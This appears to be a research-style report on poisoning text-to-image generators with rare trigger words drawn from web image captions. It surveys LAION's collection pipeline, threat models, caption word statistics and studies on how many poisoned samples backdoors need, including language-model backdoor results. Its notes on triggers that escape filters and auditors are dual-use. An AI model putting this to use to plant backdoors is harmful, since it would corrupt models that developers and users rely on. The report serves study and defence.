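# Rare Words from Web Image Captions as Triggers for Data Poisoning

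## How web captions train image generators, and how a trigger word gets in

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It learns from a very large number of images paired with text about them, and developers have long collected both from the open web. Anyone can publish a captioned image, so a stranger can try to change how a generator behaves by tampering with its training data, which security researchers call data poisoning. In one form of it, the attacker ties a hidden behaviour to a single word, the trigger, and the model works normally until somebody types that word. Attackers in the research literature usually pick a rare word, and web captions contain many of them.

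### From a web page to a training pair

A web page's code can attach a short text, called alt text, to each image. Screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the page without analysing the image. From here on, "web caption" means the text found with an image on a web page, usually its alt text, and stored with the image as a training pair.

The best-known public collection of such pairs comes from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose snapshots at the time each covered around 3 billion pages. Their software found every image with alt text, estimated the language of the text and downloaded the image. It discarded texts of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. The team then filtered the pairs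 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and places an image close to a text that describes it. They scored each pair by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors align in direction, and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates. The remaining 5.85 billion pairs fell into three groups: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion in which the software could not detect a language, many of them product names, place names and search-engine keywords.

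None of the steps that Schuhmann and colleagues describe measures how common a word is. The CLIP filter tests only whether the text matches the picture.

A LAION record holds the web address of the image, the text, the image's dimensions, the similarity score and automatic scores for watermarks and adult content. It does not hold the image. Whoever trains on the dataset downloads the pictures later, and by then the address may serve something else. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. (The caption sits in the published list, though, so a buyer of domains gets to choose the picture and has to make do with the words already there.)

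Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the attack research, was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. For newer generators, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the industry has settled on replacing short, noisy web captions with dense descriptions that a vision-language model writes from the image. Alibaba's report on its own generator, *Z-Image* (2025), describes software that first scores each alt caption against its image and discards the poor matches. A captioning model then writes new text for the remaining images, in five forms from tags to long paragraphs. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar mixture of re-captioning and automatic removal of badly mismatched or uninformative captions. In *i1* (2026), Zeng, Luo and colleagues at Princeton gave each of 168 million public images one long machine-written description.

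This should make it harder to poison a model by planting a word in alt text, because the model may never see the alt text, but it probably does not prevent it entirely. Z-Image's captioner also receives meta information about each image, so that it can name people and landmarks correctly, and it transcribes any text visible in the picture. An odd word could in principle get into the new caption either way, but none of these reports tests whether one does. Leading developers often release a model without its training data, as Zeng and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot settle the question by inspecting the captions.

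### From a prompt to a picture

A generator processes its prompt as tokens, pieces of text treated as single units. The tokenizer usually keeps a common word whole but tends to split a rare word into several common pieces. The split can be unexpected. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) note in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* that Stable Diffusion's vocabulary breaks "diffusion" into "dif" and "fusion".

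The text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors that guide the picture. Another part of the model, the denoiser, starts from random noise in a compressed image format and removes a little of that noise at each step. A mechanism called cross-attention lets each token's vector influence particular regions of the image. When the noise is gone, a decoder expands the result into pixels.

Training runs this backwards. The software compresses a real image, adds a known amount of noise, and has the denoiser predict that noise with the caption's vectors as a hint. Stable Diffusion's training minimises

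$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $z_t$ is the noisy compressed image at step $t$, $c$ is the caption as the text encoder represents it, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's guess. The formula has no term for whether a caption is honest. If some word reliably accompanies some kind of picture, the denoiser can lower its error by using the word, whoever put it there.

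Two changes in recent models could affect how they handle rare words. Text encoders have moved from CLIP to the language model T5 and then to general-purpose language models, as Zeng and colleagues recount. These newer encoders were trained on far more text than captions, so a word that is rare in captions may not be rare in their training data. Developers also now often have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the generator, as i1 and Z-Image can do, so a word the user types may not reach the encoder.

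### The varnook and the teapot

As a harmless example, an attacker might want any prompt containing the invented word "varnook" to produce a blue teapot. The attacker adds some photographs of blue teapots to the training data, with captions that contain the word. Each image and its caption form a poisoned pair, which is a pair added to plant a behaviour. If training works as the attacker hopes, "a bicycle on a beach" still produces a bicycle, but "a varnook bicycle on a beach" produces a teapot. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and "varnook" is its trigger.

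Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, put the two halves of this into symbols. Write $\mathcal{G}(x \mid p)$ for the spread of pictures $x$ that the tampered model produces from a prompt $p$, and $\mathcal{G}^*$ for the same in an untouched model. With $p^\tau$ as the prompt plus trigger and $c_t$ as the attacker's target, the attacker wants

$$\mathcal{G}(x \mid p^\tau) \approx \mathcal{G}(x \mid c_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{G}(x \mid p) \approx \mathcal{G}^*(x \mid p).$$

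Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that yield the attacker's intended content. If 180 of 200 prompts containing "varnook" produce teapots, the rate is 90 percent. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the poisoned model still renders correctly. If 194 of 200 come out right, it is 97 percent.

Both figures depend on how the images are judged. Wang and colleagues used human annotators, who each looked at one image at a time, and an automatic test based on CLIP similarity. The two methods often agree to within a few points, but they can differ widely. For BAGM, an older attack that the team reran for comparison, clean accuracy on captions from the COCO dataset was 77.2 percent by human judgement and 34.2 percent by the automatic test, with 500 planted concepts in the model. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare without knowing how each was measured.

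Suppose the model splits "varnook" into two tokens, "var" and "nook", and a user who asks for "a cosy reading nook" gets a teapot. This is a false activation, in which the backdoor fires on a prompt that does not contain the full trigger. Zhai and colleagues observed this when they used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger. After straightforward poisoning, the image patch they had planted also appeared for prompts with only some of those words. A model can have this fault despite high clean accuracy, since a general set of test prompts may rarely include the word "nook".

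The corpus frequency of a word such as "varnook" is the share of captions in a dataset that contain it. A rare word has a low corpus frequency, though studies use different cutoffs. Prior activation is the effect a word already has on the images an unpoisoned model generates. Even an invented word can have some, because it is made up of ordinary tokens with their own associations, so researchers need to measure it.

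Some backdoors are more selective than the teapot example. In Wang and colleagues' Hydra attack, a trigger works only alongside an assigned concept. A similar "varnook" trigger would turn bicycles into teapots but would not affect dogs.

### Two routes into a model

The attacker in the teapot story "adds to the training data", and the phrase hides the most important difference between published attacks.

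On the web route, an outsider publishes poisoned pairs, but somebody else has to scrape them, keep them through every filter, and train on them. The attacker cannot choose what fraction of the data the pairs will make up, cannot change the training procedure, and may never learn whether the attack worked. The match filter is meant to remove mismatches such as the caption "a varnook bicycle" under a picture of a teapot. "Varnook, blue teapot" should pass, but "teapot" already describes the picture, so the model will probably link "varnook" to it less strongly.

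On the shared-model route, the attacker downloads a released model, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on poisoned pairs, and uploads the result as an ordinary model. The attacker chooses the word, the number of pairs and the training method, and can test the backdoor before release. Zhai and colleagues, who assumed this level of access, added a term to the training formula to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, which an outsider posting on the web could not do. Their quickest backdoor took under two hours to install. They also consider a victim who hires an untrustworthy firm to do the training, which gives the attacker the same control.

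NIST distinguishes data poisoning, where the adversary controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model. Research papers use such terms more loosely, so it is safer to look at what the attacker controls than at the label. Zhai and colleagues use "data poisoning" in their title, but the attacker in their threat model controls training. The attacker in *Awakening the Hydra* also trains on poisoned pairs, but the paper calls its setting weight poisoning.

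Web captions can supply trigger words on both routes, which adds to the confusion between them. Wang and colleagues drew Hydra's candidate words from low-frequency words in LAION text, but they did not poison LAION. Their attackers fine-tune a model that they already hold. The attack success rate was about 95 percent with eight attackers and 500 planted concept pairs in one model, but because the attackers had that much control, the result is weak evidence about what a stranger could achieve by publishing captions.

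Most experiments also assume that the attacker has some access to or control over training. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) states that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models do. That is slightly too strong, since Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that works by poisoning data without changing the fine-tuning procedure. There is also a middle case, in which a hobbyist fine-tunes on a few thousand scraped images and faces a much higher risk from poisoned web data than a company training on billions.

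### Inconspicuous to whom?

The usual argument for a rare trigger is that nobody will notice it. NIST's glossary includes rarity in its definition of a trojan, a near-synonym of backdoor. The trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment" so that it neither disturbs normal use nor makes users suspicious. For an image generator, that environment is the stream of prompts, and a word can be rare in prompts but common in captions, or the reverse. A product code might appear in a million shop captions and never in a prompt. There are also at least four observers who could notice a trigger, and they look at different things.

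Human review of captions is the easiest safeguard to get past. At one second per caption, reading all of LAION-5B would take 185 years. A reviewer who reads only a sample and happens to come across "varnook" will likely take it for a brand name.

An automatic data filter can check every caption and count how often each word appears. A rarity filter flags text that contains an infrequent or improbable word, so it can flag "varnook" because the word is rare. The flag is less useful if many harmless captions are flagged too. If the attacker shares a poisoned model instead of poisoned captions, neither a filter nor a human reader can check the captions, because they never leave the attacker's computer.

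A monitor of user prompts works after release, on either route, and may apply its own rarity filter. It checks only what people type. Zhai and colleagues' main trigger was a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. A person reading the prompt would not see it, but a program that lists the prompt's characters would find it immediately. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home may well have no monitor.

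The auditor of a finished model usually has only the model's weights. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, built a multi-year programme around this situation because organisations often take models from vendors or open repositories with little or no view of the training data, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Hosting platforms give the auditor only limited help. Safe file formats stop a downloaded model from running malicious code on the user's machine, but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, they do not address malicious behaviour in the model itself, and no standard integrity check exists across platforms. Without a caption or prompt that contains "varnook", the auditor must either guess the word from among all the strings that somebody might type or find some trace that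 it has left inside the model.

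## How many rare words web caption datasets contain

Two research teams have counted the words in captions from different subsets of LAION-5B. One found 22,833 and the other about 555 million, roughly 24,000 times as many. Most of the gap comes from how each team defined a word, and little of it from the difference in subsets.

### Dictionary words in LAION-Aesthetic

The smaller figure, 22,833 English words, comes from *Nightshade*, in which Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied how many training images are associated with an ordinary word. They used LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B that software selected for attractive pictures, and reported that it had 600 million image-caption pairs. They reached the word count by checking the caption words against the Open Multilingual WordNet, a lexical database, and discarding invalid ones. They then treated each noun as a "concept" and measured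 how often it appeared in the dataset.

The frequencies form a long tail, meaning that a few words appear in a great many captions and most words appear in very few. More than 92 percent of the concepts each appear in less than 0.04 percent of the pairs, or 240,000 images. The team also listed ten words that are popular in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Here are seven of them, with the percentages converted into image counts:

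| Word | Share of captions with the word | Approximate images | Share including related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 1.69% |
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 0.104% |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 | 0.047% |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 0.036% |
| neon | 0.024% | 144,000 | 0.93% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% |

(The image counts assume 600 million pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues describe LAION-Aesthetic as a subset of 120 million, so the two teams probably mean different releases. With the smaller number, the same percentages would give a fifth as many images.)

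A cutoff of 0.04 percent is a generous definition of "rare". It includes "anime", a word many people type, which has 162,000 images. That suited Shan and colleagues, whose attack corrupts how a model draws everyday words and needs no trigger. They write in their abstract that a typical concept has training samples "on the order of thousands", but even "alien", the least common word in their table, has about 52,000. Many less common words presumably have far fewer. A trigger like "varnook" would be much rarer still, but the dictionary check removes it before counting. The 22,833 figure therefore doesn't show how many such strings the captions contain.

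The last column of the table gives what the team calls semantic frequency. They ran each noun through CLIP's text encoder, treated two words as related if their vectors lay less than 4.8 apart, a threshold based on measured distances between synonyms, and added up the captions for each word and its relatives. The distribution still has a long tail, with more than 92 percent of concepts each linked to less than 0.2 percent of the pairs. But some words rank very differently by this measure. "Anime" and "neon" have nearly the same corpus frequency, yet the semantic frequency of "neon" is about 26 times as high. If CLIP's distances are a fair guide, a model trains on far more images related to "neon" than the word's own count suggests, so a low corpus frequency does not show that the model has learned little about a word.

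### Every distinct string in LAION-2B-en

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) applied the same measurements to ten large text collections, including LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, with 2.32 billion captions. Their software split each caption by the Unicode standard's rules for word boundaries and used no dictionary, so it counted part numbers and punctuation marks as well as words. The team calls the resulting pieces tokens, but this report calls them strings because they differ from the tokens that a generator's own tokenizer produces. The captions contained 29.6 billion strings, and the median caption had 10 strings, or 54 characters. The team estimated that the captions contained 554,850,812 "unique unigrams" (a unigram is a single string). That is 1.9 percent of the total, though the paper's running text gives 1.8 percent.

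The paper does not define "unique", but the arithmetic suggests that it means distinct, so that "beach" counts once however often it appears. The word could also mean that a string occurs exactly once in the whole dataset, and the figure appears in a passage on the least common strings, which might support that reading.

In *What's in my big data?*, "unique" almost certainly means distinct, rather than occurring only once. According to the documentation of the paper's code, the software approximates the most and least common strings with counting Bloom filters. A counting Bloom filter is a fixed-size table of counters. The software maps each string to one or more counters and adds one to each, without storing the string itself. For The Stack, a collection of program code, the paper reports 4,294,966,820 unique unigrams, which is 476 short of $2^{32}$. A table with $2^{32}$ counters would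 give such a figure if almost all of them were in use, and a counter comes into use as soon as any string is mapped to it. If the figure covered only strings that occur once, nearly every counter would have to stand at exactly one, and the other 476 would have to absorb almost all of The Stack's 1.5 trillion strings.

The estimate is likely to be too low, because as a table fills up, a new string can land on counters that are already in use, and the software then treats it as one it has already seen. This probably makes The Stack's figure much too low. LAION-2B-en's figure is only about an eighth of $2^{32}$, so the problem should be much smaller there if the team used a table of the same size.

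If the estimate is right, someone who read all of LAION-2B-en would meet a new string about once every four captions, on average. The 1.9 percent is the number of distinct strings divided by the total number of strings, not the share of caption text that is rare. The average string appears about 53 times, but most will appear far less often because a few very common strings account for so many of the appearances. Fewer than 555 million strings can appear only once, so at most 24 percent of captions can contain such a string.

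Captions have an unusually large vocabulary for the amount of text. Elazar and colleagues show this by measuring distinct strings as a percentage of all strings, which is between 0.2 and 0.6 percent for most of their other collections. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because most of those collections are much longer, and longer texts repeat more of their words. A fairer comparison is with peS2o, a collection of academic papers, which has about 50 percent more text than LAION-2B-en but little more than a third as many distinct strings (about 202 million).

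### Where the odd strings come from

Schuhmann and colleagues printed twelve randomly drawn captions, four from each of the three language groups in LAION-5B. Of the eight in the English and no-language groups, five contain a string that an English dictionary would probably not list. A caption for a power tool begins "Dynabrade 52632" and ends "(Replaces 50306 and 50346)". Another is the single hyphenated string "BMW-M2-M-Performance-Dekor-Long-Beach-Blue-05". A shoe caption opens with the code "18fcd9e025205" and then "Fila Omnispeed". Of the remaining two, one contains a singer's surname and the other a furniture model number. Eight captions are too few to estimate a percentage, but they suggest that odd strings are not unusual in this kind of text.

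The power-tool caption shows why the total number of distinct strings grows faster than the total number of dictionary words. A dictionary check keeps "angle", "wheel" and "grinder", which already appear in thousands of other captions, and drops the brand and part numbers. Software that counts every string also includes the brand and part numbers, which are the most likely to be new. Adding more shop pages therefore keeps raising the string total but barely changes the dictionary total. Misspellings have the same effect, because each wrong spelling is a new string.

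The total also depends on how software splits text and whether it keeps capital letters. Elazar and colleagues found that "T - Shirt" is one of the most common three-string sequences in LAION-2B-en, so their software evidently splits text at hyphens and keeps capitals. It would therefore split the BMW caption into mostly ordinary pieces that add little to the count, whereas software that splits only at spaces would count it as one very long word. Keeping capitals would raise the count, because "Beach", "beach" and "BEACH" would be three different strings.

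Online shops supply a lot of this text. A single Shopify server hosts about 6 percent of the images in LAION-2B-en, and Amazon and eBay are also among the largest sources. The team's search for personal data gives a rough idea of how many product codes there are. A search pattern for phone numbers produced about 14.7 million matches in the captions, but when the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 7 percent were phone numbers. The other matches, more than 13 million, presumably include many product codes from shop captions.

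Some of the rare strings are surely words from other languages. An automatic classifier labelled 95.9 percent of the LAION-2B-en captions as English, which leaves about 95 million that are in another language or that it could not place. Elazar and colleagues also display 25 of the distinct strings, and about 20 of those are Japanese or Korean. We can't use these 25 to estimate how many of the 555 million are ordinary foreign words, because the samples do not look random. In the one from C4, a collection of English web pages, every Korean string begins with one of the last five consonants of the Korean alphabet, as if the software had drawn from one end of a sorted list.

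Many odd strings in captions also come from text in the images. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software over nearly 2 billion LAION images and compared the results with the captions. More than half of the images contained text, including book covers, posters, advertisements and slides. About 15 percent of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30 percent if the comparison allowed for misread letters.

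LAION's filter, which has a similarity cutoff of 0.28 for English pairs, favours captions that repeat writing in the picture. When Lin and colleagues used software to paint over the writing, the average similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas of similar size elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326. A book title or model number therefore tends to help a pair pass the filter when it appears in both the caption and the picture. The average stayed above 0.28 even without the writing, so most of these pairs would probably have passed without it.

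A model may already associate an odd string with some meaning. "Omnispeed" may be very rare in captions, but a person who had never heard of the shoe would still guess that it had something to do with speed. The counts cannot show whether a text encoder makes a similar association, so they cannot replace measuring prior activation. The semantic frequencies in *Nightshade* do not help with such strings, because the dictionary check had already removed them.

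### Copied captions

A word's count can also be high because a caption containing it is repeated many times, even if few people use the word. About 54 percent of the captions in LAION-2B-en have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the dataset, according to Elazar and colleagues. "Front Cover" is the whole text of about a million captions, "Wall View 002" of 682,000, and "Pointwise: Reliable CFD meshing", a line about engineering software, of 320,000. These repeats put "002" in at least 0.029 percent of captions, slightly above the share for "anime" in LAION-Aesthetic, and "Pointwise" in at least 0.014 percent, above the share for "alien".

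Because captions get copied, a planted word may not stand out. Even 300 captions with the word "varnook", all under pictures of blue teapots, would look much like captions from one small shop.

A poisoned caption might still be caught. The counts cover each string in isolation, without the picture, the website or the date, and a check could combine all three. If "varnook" turned up for the first time in one month, on three newly registered websites and only with teapots, it might stand out even among half a billion other strings. Neither team set out to test this. Their counts show only that the presence of a strange word is poor evidence of an attack.

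### Caption sets with stricter cleaning

Not every caption dataset looks like LAION. Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *RedCaps*, compared three smaller ones, counting only words that occur at least ten times:

| Dataset | Captions | Distinct words | Distinct proper nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBU | about 1 million | 28,989 | 8,748 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 21,223 | 654 |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 95,777 | 38,405 |

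SBU contains captions from the photo site Flickr. CC-3M (Conceptual Captions) uses alt text, as LAION does, but the text was cleaned much more heavily. The cleaning removed captions that had no nouns, or whose nouns did not match the labels that image-recognition software gave the picture. It also replaced names with general terms, so a named actor became "actor". As a result, CC-3M has almost no proper nouns and fewer distinct words than SBU, despite having about three times as many captions.

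Desai and colleagues built RedCaps from posts in 350 Reddit forums. They lowercased the text, deleted emojis, non-Latin characters and anything in brackets, and replaced usernames with a placeholder. This removes several kinds of odd string but leaves in names and slang. The most common three-word sequence in the dataset is "itap of a", where "itap" stands for "I took a picture", a convention in one of the photography forums. "Itap" is rare in general English and would fail a dictionary check, but it is common in RedCaps, so it would be a poor choice of rare trigger for this dataset.

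SBU has about a six-hundredth as many captions as LAION-Aesthetic but yields more than its 22,833 words, even though Desai and colleagues ignored words that occur fewer than ten times. The LAION-Aesthetic total must therefore depend more on the dictionary check than on the captions. None of the three totals in the RedCaps comparison includes words below the cutoff of ten, which are among the most likely candidates for a trigger. For RedCaps, ten occurrences correspond to at most about 0.00008 percent of captions, some 480 times lower than the 0.04 percent threshold that Shan and colleagues set.

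A word like "varnook" would appear among fewer other rare words in CC-3M than in LAION, if it got in at all. CC-3M's cleaning might replace it with a general term or discard the caption, though Desai and colleagues did not test planted words. The cleaning kept only about one in 1,500 of the initial 5 billion pairs, whereas LAION's similarity filter kept roughly one in ten. A developer who wants billions of images can hardly accept that rate of loss, and machine-written captions offer a way to clean up the text without discarding the images.

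## Why a rare word should be easier to tie to a new meaning

Web captions contain many rare words that an attacker could use as triggers. A rare word helps keep the attack secret. It should also take fewer poisoned image-caption pairs to give a rare word a new meaning, because few clean captions use it in its usual sense.

A generator learns what a word means from all the training pairs that contain it. If $n$ honest captions contain a word and an attacker adds $p$ poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the word's examples is

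$$\frac{p}{p+n}.$$

Suppose the dataset has 600 million captions and the attacker adds 100 poisoned pairs, which is about one pair in six million. A word that appears in 0.1 percent of captions has 600,000 honest examples, so the poisoned pairs hardly register. For a word in 60 captions they are the majority. The last column shows what happens if the dataset grows tenfold and each word keeps its corpus frequency:

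| Honest captions with the word | Poisoned share | Poisoned share in a dataset ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.017% | 0.0017% |
| 60 | 62.5% | 14.3% |
| none | 100% | 100% |

The formula is too simple because it counts every example equally, ignores related words, and does not account for how many examples a model needs before it learns anything.

### How 100 images changed a common word

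Nightshade, an attack by Shan and colleagues, is the obvious counterexample because it targets everyday words. After an attack on "dog", a request for a dog produces a cat. "Dog" appears in about 0.1 percent of captions, so by simple counting 100 poisoned pairs should have no effect. Yet when the team added 100 optimised pairs per concept to the training data for SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, about 85 percent of the images for an attacked word showed the wrong thing.

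The Nightshade paper's explanation is that unpoisoned examples partly cancel each other out. Pictures with "dog" in the caption vary in breed, setting and quality, and many show other things too, so they push the model's weights in different directions. Nightshade's poisoned examples all push the weights the same way. Their captions centre on the attacked word, and software alters each image slightly so that the model processes it much like a typical picture of the target, say a cat, though to a person it still looks like a dog.

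Comparing Nightshade with a cruder version of the attack gives some idea of how much this helps. The cruder version used plain mislabelled pairs, such as a photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog. It needed 750 pairs to reach 85 percent and 1,000 to pass 90, while Nightshade needed less than a fifth as many.

That still leaves a large gap, because the pretrained models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 images related to each concept, and even 1,000 mislabelled pairs are only 0.1 percent of that. The design of the experiment probably explains much of this gap. Shan and colleagues took the finished SDXL model and continued its training on the poisoned pairs plus 100,000 fresh pairs from LAION (the paper's appendix says 50,000). If related images were as common in the fresh pairs as in a dataset of 600 million, the update included only about 160 of them for the average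 concept. Adding 100 poisoned pairs would then make 38 percent of the concept's examples poisoned, and adding 1,000 would make it 86 percent. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a model trained from scratch on billions of captions than the figure of 100 images suggests.

The team trained a smaller generator from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. Each attacked concept had an average of 2,260 related clean images. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs gave a success rate of 77 percent, as judged by an automatic classifier, and adding 1,000 gave 92 percent, although the poisoned pairs were still a minority of the related examples (18 and 31 percent). The scoring may explain part of this, because an image counted as a success if the classifier did not recognise the original concept, whether or not it showed the attacker's target. Making a model fail to draw a dog is presumably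 easier than making it draw a cat instead.

The best support for the competing-examples argument comes from a further test on this smaller model, in which the researchers added more clean images related to the attacked concept. The number of Nightshade pairs needed for 90 percent success rose linearly, and averaged about 2 percent of the related clean images. So honest examples do protect a word, but one optimised pair can outweigh about fifty of them. (For the 986,000 images behind the average concept in the pretrained models, 2 percent would be nearly 20,000 poisoned pairs. That 100 were enough is another sign that the competition came mainly from the small update.)

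It is less clear which honest examples count. Shan and colleagues ran the mislabelling attack on 15 objects and found that success correlated only weakly with a word's own frequency, but strongly with its semantic frequency, which includes captions for related words. The damage also spread to related words. When 100 Nightshade pairs targeted one concept in SDXL, the failure rate was 76 percent for the concepts closest to it in the text encoder's vector space, 22 percent for more distant ones, and 5 percent for unrelated concepts, which is within a clean model's normal error rate.

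All 15 objects were ordinary things, so the test did not cover words like "varnook". But it suggests that a word that appears in 60 captions is an easy target only if the encoder places it far from common words. If the encoder places "varnook" close to "nook", captions about reading nooks may help determine its meaning.

### Why a bigger dataset may not protect against a rare trigger

The last row of the table implies that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs should not depend on the size of the dataset if no clean caption contains the trigger, because extra clean captions then do not dilute the trigger.

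Experiments on language models fit this well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted documents that trained the models to produce gibberish after a short artificial tag. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016 percent for the largest. Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. Getting GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger phrase more than 80 percent of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

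The team did not vary how often the trigger occurred in clean data, so the near-constant number of poisoned examples is consistent with the competing-examples argument but is not a test of it. The artificial tag presumably almost never occurs in ordinary text. If the trigger were a common word, a larger dataset would contain more ordinary uses of it, and the required number of poisoned examples might well rise, as it did for Nightshade.

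The same experiments also show that a model needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however large their share, which the formula leaves out. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, even though nearly all the trigger's examples must have been poisoned. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar minimum in 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model that operates software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples were about half of the data. The minimum evidently depends on the model and the behaviour, so none of these numbers carries over to image generators. But a word with 60 honest captions and 100 poisoned ones could keep its old meaning because 100 is too few.

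Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the backdoor almost disappeared after enough further training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor created with 2,500 poisoned documents worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts after the model had gone through the usual later stages of training.

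### How honest captions can help the attacker

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger, provided it does not contain the trigger. In the cases discussed so far, it was either an obstacle or irrelevant.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contain no German words. Every request for a list included the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, from requests with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. In nine versions of the experiment, they removed the names from all the examples, and the German answers disappeared every time.

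The proposed explanation is that clean examples change which feature the model links to the behaviour. In the poisoned examples, the name always appears with the task of listing numbers, so the model can learn to link the German habit to either. Without clean examples, it links the habit to the task, which is more prominent, and the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the habit, so only the name still predicts the habit.

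Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The fraction of the behaviour that carries over to prompts with the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises that to 76 percent. Further clean data barely helps, because the term $c/n_p$ remains, and only more poison can shrink it.

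For an image generator, the equivalent would be a picture of a teapot captioned "a varnook bicycle on a beach". A model trained only on such pairs might associate teapots with bicycles or beaches. But a web dataset also contains many correctly captioned pictures of bicycles and beaches, and those captions don't include "varnook". If the same mechanism operates in image generators, the attacker does not need to add these contrasting examples.

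This is uncertain, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and did not test pretraining. Their only image experiment used a classifier of handwritten digits, with a white patch in the corner as the trigger. After training on 500 poisoned digits, the classifier misread 9.8 percent of patched digits from unpoisoned classes. When they added 9,000 clean digits without the patch, that figure rose to 60.5 percent. But one of the language models learned the German behavior without any clean data when it was trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

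Michael is a common name, but it worked as a trigger because no clean example in that dataset contained it. On this account, a word's absence from the clean training data is the important property, and its rarity in the language at large matters only as a rough guide to that absence.

### A rare string can be made of common tokens

Counting whole words also assumes that the model takes whole words as input. If the tokenizer splits "varnook" into "var" and "nook", the string may be absent from the dataset even though the model has already been trained on both pieces.

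*Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the clearest example of how this can defeat an attack. The researchers trained models that continue a DNA sequence as a language model continues text. They planted short trigger sequences in the training data, each followed by a fixed continuation that the model was meant to reproduce. One model reads every six letters of DNA as a single token, so a 12-letter trigger based on the TATA box, a common genetic signal, consisted of two tokens. The full 12-letter string was rare, and the researchers removed the training windows in which that token pair occurred naturally. But the second token was the third most common of the 4,096 six-letter tokens.

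The trigger never worked, even when poisoned samples made up 2 percent of the training data. Two other triggers, which ended in much rarer tokens, worked almost every time. Koilakos and colleagues traced the failure to the trigger's second token. Replacing it changed the model's prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing the first, so the model was mostly predicting from the second token. That token had occurred about 31 million times naturally and about 27,000 times in poisoned samples. They compare the choice to using "the" as a trigger in English.

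Token frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though. The team's other model reads one letter at a time, so all its tokens are extremely common, yet a 14-letter trigger with the same ending worked more than 92 percent of the time. Even the successful triggers in the six-letter model had only one poisoned example for every 220 to 250 natural occurrences of the final token, compared with one for every 1,150 for the failed trigger. Success seems to depend on whether the model uses the whole combination of tokens or relies on one common piece of it. The failed trigger may also have been unusually hard because its last token is normally followed by another copy of itself, a strong pattern that the poisoned examples had to override.

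The DNA results don't show that the rarest string is the easiest to plant, either. One of the working triggers did not occur anywhere in the training data, yet in both models it needed more poison than a natural binding-site sequence did. (It also had a more complicated continuation to learn, so the comparison isn't clean.)

Evidence from language models also suggests that the combination of words matters. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) looked for phrases that were rare in general text, so that the model would not already associate them with something else. Short medical phrases were rare enough but caused many false activations. Long, structured triggers caused few, even though some of their parts were more common, so length appeared to matter more than rarity.

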